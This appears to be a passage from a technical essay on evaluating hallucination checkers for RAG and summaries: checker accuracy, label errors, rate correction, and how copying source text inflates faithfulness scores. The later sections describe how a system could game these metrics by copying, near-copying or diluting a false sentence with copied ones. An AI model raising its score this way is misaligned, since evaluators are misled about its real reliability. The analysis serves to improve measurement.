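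The simplest option is a general NLI model, trained on public datasets of premise-hypothesis pairs but no labelled summaries. Faujdar and Kadvani (2026), in *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?*, tested one that runs on a laptop and checks about four responses a second. The model is a 184-million-parameter version of DeBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, the fact-checking dataset FEVER and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), whose hypotheses people wrote so that earlier models would misclassify them. On HaluEval, a benchmark whose errors ChatGPT was prompted to write, it reached a ROC-AUC of 79.5 for question answering but only 56.7 for summaries. Much of the failure on summaries came from the input limit, because the model received only the first 800 characters of each document and the median document had 3,458. Splitting the documents into chunks, much as SummaC does, raised the figure to 68.3 but took about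 twenty times the computation.

*Can We Trust the Judges?* (2026) also reports good results for a dedicated NLI model. The experiment measured how closely each method's score followed errors planted in answers. The scores of an NLI model checking sentences split by a language model had a correlation of −0.82 with the errors, compared with −0.63 for a small language model that judged the answers directly. However, planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones.

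Some developers train checkers on planted errors. Kryściński and colleagues, who had found NLI models close to chance on summaries, trained a checker called FactCC on sentences from news articles. For supported examples, they kept the sentences unchanged or paraphrased them by translating them into another language and back. For unsupported examples, they swapped names, numbers or pronouns, or added or removed a negation. FactCC reached 74% balanced accuracy on the same summaries. This method produces unlimited training data without human labels, but the errors are crude. To get more natural errors, Utama and colleagues (*Falsesum*, 2022) trained a language model to rewrite human-written summaries with wrong or invented details, and added the results to ordinary NLI data.

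Testing a checker on artificial errors can greatly overstate how well it detects natural ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, fine-tuned the same language model as a detector for several datasets. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.996 out of 1 on HaluEval's artificial errors, but only 0.67 and 0.66 on two datasets of errors that language models had made unprompted. One of these was RAGTruth, in which people marked the unsupported passages in responses by six language models.

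Other checkers use broader training data. The TRUE benchmark's checker, a language model with 11 billion parameters, was trained on a mixture of NLI datasets. AlignScore was trained on several tasks that compare two texts, such as NLI, paraphrase detection and question answering. The first MiniCheck models used synthetic examples written by GPT-4. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Verifying the Verifiers* that the later Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B was trained on 14,000 pairs from ANLI and 21,000 synthetic examples written by Llama 3.1 405B. They found that the model did well for its size but fell clearly behind larger models when a claim required several steps of reasoning. Training on more examples of that kind narrowed the gap.

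Commercial detectors are harder to assess because their makers disclose less. The best known is the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM) from Vectara, which sells RAG software and uses HHEM to rank language models by hallucination rate. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), most of them at Vectara, keep the details of HHEM's training confidential in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, but note that the training data included RAGTruth's training set. The open version has only 110 million parameters, so it takes very little compute to run.

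A general language model can act as a checker without special training. The user gives it the source, the response and a definition of support, and asks for a verdict, so the checker is easy to adapt, for example to a policy on outside knowledge. Adding worked examples to the prompt improved 11 of the 12 language models that Seo and colleagues tested, and OpenAI's o1 with examples came first overall. The main drawback is cost. Checking every claim in the LLM-AggreFact benchmark could cost $100 with GPT-4 and as little as $1 with a small model, according to *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*.

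Two models can also apply the same instructions differently. Valjakka and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 identical faithfulness instructions. Of the 499 answers that their annotator had judged factually correct, GPT-5.4 flagged 381 as unfaithful and Claude flagged 84. Many of these flags may be right, since a true statement is still unfaithful if the source doesn't support it. But switching from one model to the other will change the measured hallucination rate even if the responses stay the same.

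In 2026 several companies released *decision models*, which choose from a fixed set of answers and return a probability for each, without writing any text. They accept any question, as prompted language models do, but cost far less. In *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, Do Rosario and Atef (2026) compared a decision model called Jev with GPT-6 Astra. Checking 1,000 claims cost about five cents with Jev and $8.93 with Astra, and the two had nearly the same balanced accuracy.

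Question-answering metrics such as QAFactEval work differently: they generate questions about the response, answer them from the source, and check whether the answers match.

Tamber and colleagues compared several of these checkers on four sets of summaries. The table gives each checker's balanced accuracy, in percent, when it received the whole summary at once.

| Checker | Parameters | AggreFact | RAGTruth | MeetingBank | FaithBench |
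|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlignScore-large | 355 million | 72.7 | 52.8 | 57.4 | 50.3 |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 355 million | 74.2 | 66.3 | 54.4 | 55.0 |
| HHEM-2.1-Open | 110 million | 76.6 | 64.4 | 69.4 | 52.6 |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck | 7 billion | 79.9 | 79.4 | 78.8 | 55.7 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | undisclosed | 80.4 | 85.1 | 81.6 | 62.5 |

The AggreFact summaries come from systems older than ChatGPT, and all five checkers score within eight points of each other on them. On RAGTruth, which contains summaries by language models, their scores span 32 points. A checker's results on old summaries are therefore a poor guide to its results on current ones. Part of the 32-point spread comes from giving the checkers whole summaries. When the researchers split the RAGTruth summaries into claims, all three smaller checkers improved, AlignScore by 15 points, but Bespoke-MiniCheck lost six.

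### Testing a checker against human labels

To test a checker, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Two rates describe the result:

- *Sensitivity* (Se) is the share of unsupported statements that the checker flags.
- *Specificity* (Sp) is the share of supported statements that it passes.

Some papers swap the two terms because they treat support as the positive result. Balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, is the same either way.

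Ordinary accuracy, the share of correct verdicts, is misleading when most claims are supported. The RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact contains 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones. A checker that labels every claim as supported would be 92% accurate on it, but its balanced accuracy would be only 50%.

LLM-AggreFact calculates balanced accuracy for each of its 11 datasets and then averages the results. This matters because the mix of labels varies so much between datasets. Do Rosario and Atef found that Jev scored 73.3% by this method but 79.3% when they pooled all the claims first. In the pool, specificity depends mostly on the datasets with many supported claims, and sensitivity mostly on those with many unsupported ones, so the pooled figure combines two rates from largely different kinds of text.

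A single number also hides which kind of error a checker makes. Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, tested six models on 2,675 RAGTruth responses. Perplexity's decision model Decider and the language model GPT-6 Sol tied at 82.7% balanced accuracy, with opposite errors:

| | Hallucinations missed | False alarms | Would flag if 5% of responses were unfaithful |
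|---|---|---|---|
| Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | 6.5% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | 32.1% |

The last column is calculated from the other two. For Decider, it is 0.05 × 0.685 + 0.95 × 0.032 = 0.065. GPT-6 Sol would be the better choice for screening medical answers before a doctor reviews them, because it misses few errors. But its raw flag rate would be useless for estimating how often a system hallucinates, because most of the flags would be false alarms. When errors are rare, that estimate depends mainly on specificity.

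The threshold determines the trade-off between the two rates. A checker that passes a statement only at a probability of 0.8 has higher sensitivity and lower specificity than the same checker with a threshold of 0.5. LLM-AggreFact doesn't allow a different threshold for each dataset, but its maintainers recommend exploring this in practice. ROC-AUC requires no threshold because it depends only on how the checker ranks statements, so it doesn't show how the checker will perform at the threshold someone uses.

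### The leading checkers in late 2026

LLM-AggreFact's test set has 29,320 claims. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, checked its public leaderboard on 15 November 2026 and found decision models in the top five places:

| Model | Developer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nimble-v4-max | Bespoke Labs | 79.5% |
| Clef | Cloudflare | 79.0% |
| Decider v1.2 | Perplexity | 78.7% |
| Jev 1.13.0 | TypeSafe | 78.7% |
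| d1-ultra | Liquid AI | 78.5% |

Their own product, GauntletScore, combines the verdicts of two decision models and a general language model. It scored 79.51%, with a 95% confidence interval of 78.5% to 80.5%. That interval is wider than the gap between first and fifth place, so the order of the top five is mostly noise, and price or type of error is a better basis for choosing between them.

Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, released in 2024, once led this benchmark with 77.4%, according to Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke MiniCheck*. The best score has risen by only about two points since then, although general language models have improved greatly.

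Scores also vary widely around the average depending on the kind of text. Nimble-v4-max scores 90.5% on RAGTruth but 60.4% on ExpertQA, which consists of long answers to specialists' questions, and the other four leaders score at most 60.6% there. A team checking answers like these is unlikely to get close to 79% from any of the five.

A checker therefore needs to be tested on text like the text it will score. *MuninAI* (2026) tested a small MiniCheck model on 120 RAGTruth responses before using it to check a research assistant's answers. The ROC-AUC was 95.0 for question answering, the task the model was needed for, but 70.8 and 72.3 for RAGTruth's other two tasks, summarising articles and describing businesses from structured data. A project that needed to check summaries would have had reason to look for another checker.

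### Hard cases

In *FaithBench*, Bao, Li and colleagues (2025) tested checkers only on difficult summaries. They ran five well-known detectors on summaries by ten language models and selected source passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. After removing unsuitable passages, they had 750 summaries of 75 passages.

Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the problems in each summary and sorted them into three categories. An *unwanted* hallucination contradicts the passage or adds something that is neither supported nor true. A *benign* one is not in the passage, but a reader would accept it because it agrees with common knowledge or sound reasoning. A *questionable* one is one that people may reasonably disagree about. The researchers counted unwanted and questionable hallucinations as errors and accepted benign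 ones, so their criterion is more lenient than strict faithfulness.

Of 20 combinations of model and method, the best was GPT-4o with RAGAS, a method that splits the summary into claims. It reached 62.31% balanced accuracy, while 14 combinations scored below 57%. GPT-4o scored 56.18% with a simple prompt and 52.19% when prompted to reason first.

The selection guarantees low scores for the detectors used in it, so these figures do not show that checkers are close to useless on ordinary text. If two checkers disagree about every summary, one of them is wrong each time, and their balanced accuracies average exactly 50%. The selection also inflates the hallucination rates. Even GPT-4o, which had the lowest rate of unwanted hallucinations, produced them in 40% of its summaries. FaithBench does show that a checker can do well on average but be close to random on the cases where a second opinion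 would be most useful.

Human annotators also found these cases hard. When they worked alone, their agreement beyond chance was sometimes as low as 0. After they discussed their differences, it rose to 0.749 for telling consistent summaries from unwanted hallucinations, but it was lower when the other two categories were included.

Tamber and colleagues got much better results by showing the checker how people had judged similar cases. Their method, FaithJudge, gives a language model the article, the summary to judge, and other summaries of the same article with annotators' comments. On FaithBench, the model sees nine of these other summaries as examples. With OpenAI's o3-mini as the judge, FaithJudge had a balanced accuracy of 84.0%.

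This score is best compared with that of o3-mini without the annotated examples, which was at most 68.8% on the same selection of summaries, so the examples added about 15 points. It is not comparable with the 62.31% above, because the researchers left out summaries whose majority label was benign or questionable. The judge flagged 322 of 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations (Se = 0.81) and passed 176 of 203 consistent ones (Sp = 0.87).

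FaithJudge also passed 50 of the 84 summaries labelled benign, although all 84 should fail under a strict faithfulness criterion. Its bigger limitation is that it needs human annotations of other responses to the same source. That is practical for a leaderboard where every new model summarises the same articles, but not for a search assistant that retrieves different passages for every question.

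### Errors in the labels

All these figures depend on the human labels being correct. Seo and colleagues checked the labels for 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including all 11 in LLM-AggreFact. They found 117 wrong labels (6.7%) and 159 claims (9.1%) on which reasonable readers could disagree. In one ambiguous case, the claim used "Red Devils" and the document used "United". A football fan would recognise both as names for Manchester United, but another annotator might not.

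Correcting the labels and removing the ambiguous claims changed the ranking. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B dropped from second to fifth place among nine checkers, behind three larger models it had previously outranked. The procedure may have somewhat favoured large language models. People reviewed a claim only if at least one of four such models gave a different label and other language models rated the reasoning as valid, so nobody reviewed mistakes that all four models shared with the original annotators. The researchers left those four models out of the ranking, but related models may reason similarly.

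Label errors may explain part of the slow progress on LLM-AggreFact. With 6.7% of labels wrong and half of the ambiguous claims counted as mistakes, a perfect checker would score only about 89%. This estimate is rough, and the true ceiling could be lower, because Seo and colleagues discarded about 45% of the claims as too vague or too easy before they looked for errors. The current leaders still score somewhat less than ten points below the estimated ceiling.

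Such errors matter most in small datasets. The AggreFact-CNN test set, which consists of news summaries, has only 57 unsupported claims. GauntletScore caught 33 of them, and one of the decision models it combines caught 21 when used alone. Those 12 additional claims account for most of GauntletScore's lead over that model on this dataset, and the lead on this dataset accounts for almost half of the overall lead. When Seo and colleagues corrected labels and removed ambiguous cases in a sample from AggreFact-CNN, the number of unsupported claims fell from 47 to 21. If the test labels are similarly unreliable, GauntletScore's lead on this dataset could easily be an artefact of the labels.

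*Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares RAGTruth with a relabelled version and finds errors in the other direction too. The labels differ on 1,546 responses. In 676 of these, the original annotators marked no hallucination and the new labels include at least one. In one example, the source says that 100 people fell ill, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response says "100 passengers and 5 crew". The original annotators missed this error. Since HHEM's developers trained it on RAGTruth, it may have learned to miss similar errors.

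Annotators are more likely to make mistakes when sources are long. Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators in two rounds to label answers based on retrieved documents, some of them very long. Individual annotators were right only about 77% of the time. When two agreed, they were right 89% of the time, so the researchers collected up to six labels for each sentence. A team that tests its checker against one person's quick labels may be measuring that person's errors as much as the checker's.

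Labels produced by a language model are cheaper than human labels but can be less accurate. In the same study, they were 74.9% accurate. A prompted judge was 93.0% accurate when tested against these labels but only 73.8% accurate against human labels, probably because the judge and the model-produced labels shared many mistakes. *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) proposes having a language model assess each case before people decide. This saves time, but people may accept a wrong answer if it is well argued.

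### Correcting a rate for checker error

Knowing a checker's sensitivity and specificity makes it possible to estimate the true rate of unsupported statements from the flagged rate. Epidemiologists use the same correction to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

Let p be the true share of unsupported statements and q the share that the checker flags. The flagged statements are the unsupported ones that it catches and the supported ones that it rejects by mistake:

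q = p × Se + (1 − p) × (1 − Sp)

Solving for p gives

p = (q + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)

Suppose a checker with Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.95 flags 10% of statements. The estimated true rate is (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) ÷ (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 ÷ 0.65 = 7.7%. For 1,000 statements, this means:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported | 54 | 23 | 77 |
| Supported | 46 | 877 | 923 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

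The measured rate is fairly close to the true rate only because the two kinds of error partly cancel out. Almost half of the flagged statements are supported, and the checker misses 23 unsupported ones.

The estimate is very sensitive to specificity. If Sp were 0.93 instead of 0.95, the same flagged rate would imply a true rate of 4.8%, and if it were 0.97, the true rate would be 10.4%. Changing Se from 0.60 to 0.80 only moves the estimate from 9.1% to 6.7%. Estimating a specificity of about 0.95 to within two percentage points, with 95% confidence, requires about 460 supported statements with reliable human labels.

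A weak checker makes the problem worse. The denominator, Se + Sp − 1, equals twice the balanced accuracy minus 1. At a balanced accuracy of 62%, it is only 0.24, so any error in the numerator becomes about four times as large. At 50% it is zero and no correction is possible. The formula can also return a negative rate. With Se = 0.70 and Sp = 0.95, a flagged rate of 4% gives −1.5%. This can happen by chance in a small sample, but in a large one it means the assumed specificity is too low for the text being checked.

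### Why systems need separate corrections

The correction works only if the sensitivity and specificity are right for the text being scored. Using the same values for every system assumes that the checker is equally accurate on all of them. In an invented example where this assumption fails, two systems both have a true rate of 2%, and the checker's sensitivity is 0.70 for both. One system mostly copies from the source and the other paraphrases, and the checker wrongly rejects 1% of supported copied text but 10% of supported paraphrases.

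| | Copying system | Paraphrasing system |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 2% | 2% |
| Sensitivity | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Specificity | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| Flagged rate | 2.4% | 11.2% |
| Corrected with each system's own specificity | 2% | 2% |
| Corrected with the average specificity, 0.945 | −4.8% | 8.8% |

The formula for q gives a flagged rate of 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 0.0238 for the copying system and 0.02 × 0.70 + 0.98 × 0.10 = 0.112 for the paraphrasing system. The paraphrasing system appears to hallucinate almost five times as often, although the two are equally faithful.

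Correcting both systems' rates with the average specificity makes the comparison worse. The correction subtracts the same amount from both rates and then divides them by the same number, which is smaller than 1, so the gap between the systems grows from 8.8 to 13.7 percentage points and their ranking can't change.

Differences of this size occur between real datasets. Hobbs and Hinson report error rates for one of GauntletScore's decision models on two kinds of news summary. AggreFact-CNN has summaries of several sentences, which tend to stay close to the article's wording, and AggreFact-XSum has one-sentence summaries that paraphrase heavily. The model passed 97% of supported claims in AggreFact-CNN and 77% in AggreFact-XSum, and it caught 37% and 75% of unsupported claims, respectively. If 2% of claims were unsupported, it would flag about 3% of claims like those in AggreFact-CNN and about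 25% of claims like those in AggreFact-XSum.

The two datasets also differ in length, in the systems that wrote the summaries, and probably in the quality of their labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of paraphrasing. But it does rule out using a single correction for systems with different writing styles. The safest approach is to have people label a random sample of each system's output, including statements that the checker passed, and to estimate sensitivity and specificity separately for each system. If there are too many systems for that, labelling copied and authored sentences as two separate groups takes less work, but it assumes that the checker is equally accurate on every system's paraphrases.

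## Why copying the source earns a near-perfect score

A system that answers every question by pasting in part of its source does no summarising and no reasoning. An entailment metric should still give it full marks, for the following reasons:

1. The faithfulness score is the share of a response's statements that the source entails.
2. Every sentence entails itself, because it is true in every situation in which it is true.
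3. A source entails each sentence it asserts, because the source as a whole is true only if all its sentences are.
4. The source therefore entails every sentence that a response copies from it, and a response made up only of such sentences scores 1.

None of these steps depends on how good the checker is. A checker's task is to detect entailment, and the source entails every sentence copied from it. A perfect checker would therefore pass every copied sentence, so improving a checker brings a copy's score closer to 1.

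The argument assumes that the response copies whole sentences. If a source contains the sentence "Critics were wrong to predict that the bridge would collapse in an earthquake," it doesn't entail a response that copies only "the bridge would collapse in an earthquake." The argument also assumes that the copied words keep their meaning, but a word like "he" or "that" can change its meaning when the sentences around it are missing.

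### Scores for identical texts

Neural NLI models have no built-in rule that a sentence entails itself, so they have to learn it from examples. *Adversarially Regularising Neural NLI Models to Integrate Logical Background Knowledge* (2018) tested whether three early models had learned it, using about 1.1 million sentences from the photo-caption dataset by Bowman and colleagues. Each sentence served as both premise and hypothesis. One model, cBiLSTM, failed to predict entailment 23.76% of the time, but the other two, ESIM and DAM, failed only 1.00% and 0.09% of the time, close to a perfect checker, which would never fail. The models had seen these sentences in training, so they might do somewhat worse on new text.

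Metrics that don't use entailment can have the same weakness. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (2022) describes a "copy-source test", which submits the source as the system's output. Several metrics scored this copy higher than the reference output in both summarisation and translation, even though a copy is in the wrong language for translation. The paper suggests that contest organisers compare each submission with the source and reject close matches. That would stop a system that copies everything, but not one that copies half of its sentences.

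### Copied passages in the ALCE benchmark

In *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023) tested copying on ALCE, a benchmark for search assistants. A system receives a question and retrieved 100-word passages, and has to cite passages for every sentence of its answer. The NLI model from the TRUE benchmark then checks the citations in two ways.

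*Citation recall* measures whether the citations support the answer. A sentence scores 1 if it cites at least one passage and the cited passages, joined together, entail it, and 0 otherwise. An answer's citation recall is the average over its sentences. Despite the name, it measures how faithful each sentence is to the passages it cites, not how many facts the answer recalls.

*Citation precision* measures whether the citations are necessary. A citation is irrelevant if its passage doesn't support the sentence by itself and the sentence's other citations support the sentence without it. For example, if a sentence cites passages A, B and C, and B and C together entail the sentence but A alone does not, the citation of A is irrelevant. A citation scores 1 if its sentence has a recall of 1 and the citation is not irrelevant. The citation precision of an answer is the average score of its citations.

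Gao and colleagues tried two shortcuts on ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions that each need several short answers. For example, an answer to "When did the US break away from England?" should mention both the declaration of independence in 1776 and the Treaty of Paris in 1783. One shortcut returned the top-ranked passage as the answer and cited it, and the other returned only its first two sentences. The table compares both shortcuts with the 2023 version of ChatGPT, which received five passages.

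| Answer | Citation recall | Citation precision | Fluency | Answer recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 73.6 | 72.5 | 66.6 | 40.4 |
| Top passage | 99.4 | 99.4 | 20.8 | 35.1 |
| First two sentences of top passage | 98.7 | 98.7 | 67.2 | 18.9 |

The fluency measure compares the answers statistically with human-written ones. Answer recall is the share of the expected short answers that appear word for word in the response. (For ChatGPT's citation precision, the table uses the figure from the paper's main results. The appendix on shortcuts gives 63.0.)

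The two citation scores are identical for each shortcut because each sentence has only one citation. If the cited passage supports the sentence, the citation cannot be irrelevant, so citation precision gives no extra protection against copying.

Gao and colleagues conclude that ALCE is robust to such shortcuts, because copying the whole passage lowers fluency and copying two sentences lowers answer recall. That holds for the two they tried, but the whole passage's answer recall is only 5.3 points below ChatGPT's. The five retrieved passages together contain 56.8% of the expected answers, so a response that pasted in all five would beat ChatGPT's 40.4%, and only its fluency score would be low. The researchers attribute the passage's low fluency to its length, since human answers to these questions average 65 words, and the two-sentence shortcut shows that a shorter extract can avoid the problem.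 A system that found and copied the one or two sentences containing the answers could do well on all four measures, and for a factual question that might even be a good response.

Copying did worse on ELI5, a set of "why" and "how" questions from a Reddit forum. The researchers drew three claims from each reference answer and checked whether the response entailed them. The copied top passage covered 3.0% of these claims, while ChatGPT's answers covered 12.0%. The two scored nearly the same on ROUGE-L, a traditional word-overlap measure, at 19.1 and 20.6.

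Poor retrieval explains much of the difference, since even the top five passages covered only 9.6% of the claims. ChatGPT covered more than that, so some of its correct content probably came from its own knowledge. Its citation recall on ELI5 was only 51.1. The copied passage was of little use as an answer. ChatGPT's answers were more useful partly because they went beyond their sources, which a faithfulness score counts as an error.

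### How the share of copied sentences changes the score

Most systems copy some sentences and write others. Pham and colleagues derive a formula for how this mixture affects the score. Suppose a response has *n* sentences, of which *n*_c are copied and *n*_a are authored. Let s_c be the share of the copied sentences that the source supports, s_a the share of the authored ones, and ρ = *n*_c ÷ *n* the share of sentences that are copied. The number of supported sentences is *n*_c × s_c + *n*_a × s_a. Dividing by *n* gives the score:

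R = ρ × s_c + (1 − ρ) × s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If the two support rates stay fixed, the score changes linearly with ρ. It rises with ρ whenever copied sentences are supported more often than authored ones.

Across RAGTruth's 131,087 human-labelled sentences, 1.9% of copied sentences contain an error, compared with 12.2% of authored ones. Copied sentences can contain errors because a sentence counts as copied when at least half of its words lie in long matches with the source. Among the tenth of sentences with the least copying, 13.7% have errors, compared with 0.6% among the tenth with the most.

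With these two rates, the formula gives the following results:

| Share of sentences copied | 0% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured hallucination rate | 12.2% | 10.1% | 8.1% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 1.9% |

If a system goes from copying 20% of its sentences to copying 80%, its measured rate of unsupported sentences falls from 10.1% to 4.0%, even though the sentences it writes itself are no more reliable than before. The extra copying could even hide a sharp decline in the reliability of those sentences. If 12.2% of them are unsupported when the system copies 20%, and 43% are unsupported when it copies 80%, the measured rate is 10.1% in both cases.

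The 12.2% and 1.9% come from human labels, so a perfect checker would measure about the same gap if those labels are right. A better checker would reduce only the part of copying's advantage that comes from checker errors, such as rejecting correct paraphrases. Checkers seem to have a bias of this kind. In *Spurious Correlations in Reference-Free Evaluation of Text Generation* (2022), the scores of two entailment-based metrics correlated more strongly with density than human ratings did.

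The formula doesn't predict what would happen if a system copied more, because the support rates can change too. A system might copy mainly where it would otherwise have made mistakes. Its remaining authored sentences would be the easy ones, and s_a would rise without any improvement in its writing.

Pham and colleagues also measured the gap with automatic checkers. They sampled eight answers per question from four language models on four sets of questions. According to Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, authored sentences were unsupported 1.8 to 8.1 times as often as copied ones, depending on the model and the questions. A smaller MiniCheck model also found a gap in all 16 combinations, and AlignScore found one in 15. The size of the gap varied a lot, as these results for Qwen3.5-9B show:

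| Questions | Authored sentences unsupported | Copied sentences unsupported | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ClapNQ | 3.6% | 1.1% | 2.5 |
| RAGTruth | 7.7% | 3.4% | 4.3 |
| ASQA | 15.3% | 4.2% | 11.1 |
| ELI5 | 23.9% | 3.0% | 20.9 |

The gap is the slope of the formula, so the larger it is, the more a system could gain by copying. On ClapNQ, where each question comes with one passage that answers it, the model's own sentences score nearly as high as copied ones. Copying has by far the largest effect on the score on ELI5, but there the model usually has to write a good answer itself because the passages don't contain one ready-made.

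Near-copies also have an advantage. The researchers excluded authored sentences so empty that the question alone supported them, then split the rest into thirds by similarity to the nearest sentence in the passages. Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B accepted 74.8% of the least similar third, 86.2% of the middle third and 91.4% of the most similar third. A system can therefore raise its score by lightly editing source sentences, even if a test for word-for-word copying does not detect them.

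The same pattern appears among answers to a single question. For every model and question set, answers that copied more tended to score higher, so choosing the highest-scoring of eight answers increased copying. Training on the score can increase copying much further.

### How copied sentences dilute a false one

A system can also raise its score by adding copied sentences without correcting its errors. The source text about the Golden Gate Bridge dates the opening to May 1937, so the response "The Golden Gate Bridge opened to traffic in May 1957" scores 0. Appending the first sentence of the source raises the score to 0.50, and appending the second as well raises it to 0.67.

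The response now gives two different opening dates. This doesn't lower the score, because the metric compares each sentence only with the source.

In general, a response with one false sentence and *k* supported ones scores *k* ÷ (*k* + 1):

| Copied sentences added | 0 | 1 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness score | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |

Dilution can be stronger when the metric counts claims instead of sentences. The two source sentences about the bridge contain four facts, so the response with both appended has four supported claims and one false one. It scores 0.80 by claims and 0.67 by sentences. Copying a long sentence full of names and dates could add even more supported claims.

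Dilution does not affect some ways of combining the verdicts. Under the minimum rule, the response still scores 0 no matter how many sentences the system adds. The number of unsupported statements per response doesn't fall either. But both measures improve if the system *replaces* the false sentence with a copied one. The reader benefits because the error is gone, but the change doesn't show that the system has become any better at writing supported sentences.

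### Vectara's defence of its leaderboard

Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) uses HHEM to check summaries by language models. Its FAQ addresses the objection that a model could get a perfect score by copying the source. Vectara agrees that a purely extractive summariser would score 100% and considers this correct, because such summaries would contain no hallucinations. It regards summary quality as an "orthogonal" matter that needs its own evaluation.

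Vectara also answers a question about the metric being "very hackable". It says that the leaderboard is not an open competition, that a model that only copied would do badly at any other task, and that nobody trained the ranked models on HHEM's output. It recommends against using the metric on its own.

Vectara is right that a copied summary can be faithful. A metric that penalised correct copies would flag hallucinations that don't exist. *FEQA* (2020), which proposes a faithfulness metric based on question answering, like Vectara recommends measuring quality separately, and with good reason, because summaries that select the right content are not always faithful. Some readers also want exact quotations, such as lawyers who need the wording of a contract.

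Copying can raise the faithfulness score while lowering the quality of the response. Pham and colleagues cite an evaluation of generative search engines by Nelson Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in which more precise citations went with more copying and lower usefulness ratings.

Vectara's reply also covers only models that copy everything. A more realistic comparison is between two capable models, one that copies 20% of its sentences and one that copies 80%. The second model might do very well at other tasks, because copying in summaries can be a matter of style rather than a lack of ability.

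Copying also improves a model's score on the leaderboard, which flags whole summaries rather than individual sentences. If every summary had five sentences and errors occurred independently at the rates from RAGTruth, about 41% of the summaries by the model that copies less would contain an unsupported sentence, compared with 18% for the model that copies more. The second model would rank higher even if both were equally reliable when writing their own sentences.

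The advice not to use the metric alone is sound, but the leaderboard gives readers little to combine it with. Besides the hallucination rate, it lists how many documents each model agreed to summarise and the average length of its summaries. These columns help identify models that refuse difficult documents or write only a few words, but not models that copy. In the April 2025 version, most models' summaries averaged 60 to 100 words, and a few sentences pasted from a news article could easily be that long.

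Nearly two years after the first leaderboard, Vectara introduced a harder one with more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens. The new prompt limits summaries to 20% of the article's length, so a model can no longer copy the whole article, but it can still copy a fifth of it. The prompt also includes instructions not to infer anything and to maintain the tone of the passage, which may lead models to stay close to its wording. Vectara again reports the answer rate and the average length, but no measure of copying.

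The results at launch show why such a measure would help. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest hallucination rate, at 3.3%, while the more capable Gemini 3 Pro was at 13.6%, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were both above 10%. Stronger models may really have added more unsupported material. They may also have paraphrased more, which would expose them to more errors and more false alarms. Readers can't separate these explanations without adjusting the published figures for copying.

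Vectara also says the hallucination rate in summaries is a good indication of how truthful a model is overall and how accurate it will be in RAG systems. Its defence doesn't support this broader claim. If a low rate comes from copying, it is weak evidence that the model will be reliable when it has to combine several passages or explain something in its own words.

### When copied sentences mislead

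Even a response that consists entirely of copied sentences can misinform its readers. Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, studied 1,600 summaries of news articles by 16 extractive systems. One of the articles begins roughly like this:

> Most people who try to climb Mount Everest don't reach the top. But they do leave their trash. That's why a team from the Indian army plans to go up and collect at least 4,000 kilograms of waste.

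One system copied the sentence about unsuccessful climbers and the sentence about the army team, but left out the text about trash between them. As a result, "that's why" seems to refer to the climbers' failure to reach the top instead of the trash, as it does in the article. The system copied both sentences correctly, but together they give the wrong reason for the expedition.

The researchers defined five types of error. Two annotators examined each summary. The table shows how many summaries had each type of error.

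| Error | What goes wrong | Share of summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Incorrect coreference | A word refers to something different from what it refers to in the source | 3.9% |
| Incomplete coreference | It is unclear what a word refers to | 15.4% |
| Incorrect discourse | A connecting word or a sentence fragment creates a false link | 1.1% |
| Incomplete discourse | A connecting word or a fragment lacks the context it needs | 10.7% |
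| Other misleading information | The selection gives a false or biased impression | 4.9% |

The Everest summary is a case of incorrect coreference. Another system, which copied parts of sentences, put "More than 200 climbers have died" next to "to clean up the trash". This is incorrect discourse, because it sounds as if the climbers died while cleaning, when they died trying to reach the peak. A third system began its summary with "But they do leave their trash", so readers could not tell who "they" were or what the "but" was contrasting. In the last category, a summary about a steak-eating contest could make readers think that football players and professional wrestlers had won it.

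In total, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one of these errors. However, Zhang and colleagues classify only incorrect coreference and incorrect discourse as failures of entailment, and these affected at most about 5% of the summaries. A perfect entailment metric applied to whole summaries would therefore pass at least about 95% of them, including most of the misleading ones. Abstractive summaries of the time failed entailment more often. Zhang and colleagues cite Cao and colleagues (2018), who found that about 30% of abstractive summaries from the same news dataset were not entailed by their articles.

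The risk depends on how a system selects its sentences. A baseline that always copied the first three sentences of the article had the fewest problems, because those sentences stayed in order and kept most of their context. Two systems that chose sentences or fragments to match a human-written summary as closely as possible had the most problems. They often picked from the middle of the article, where sentences depend more on what comes before them.

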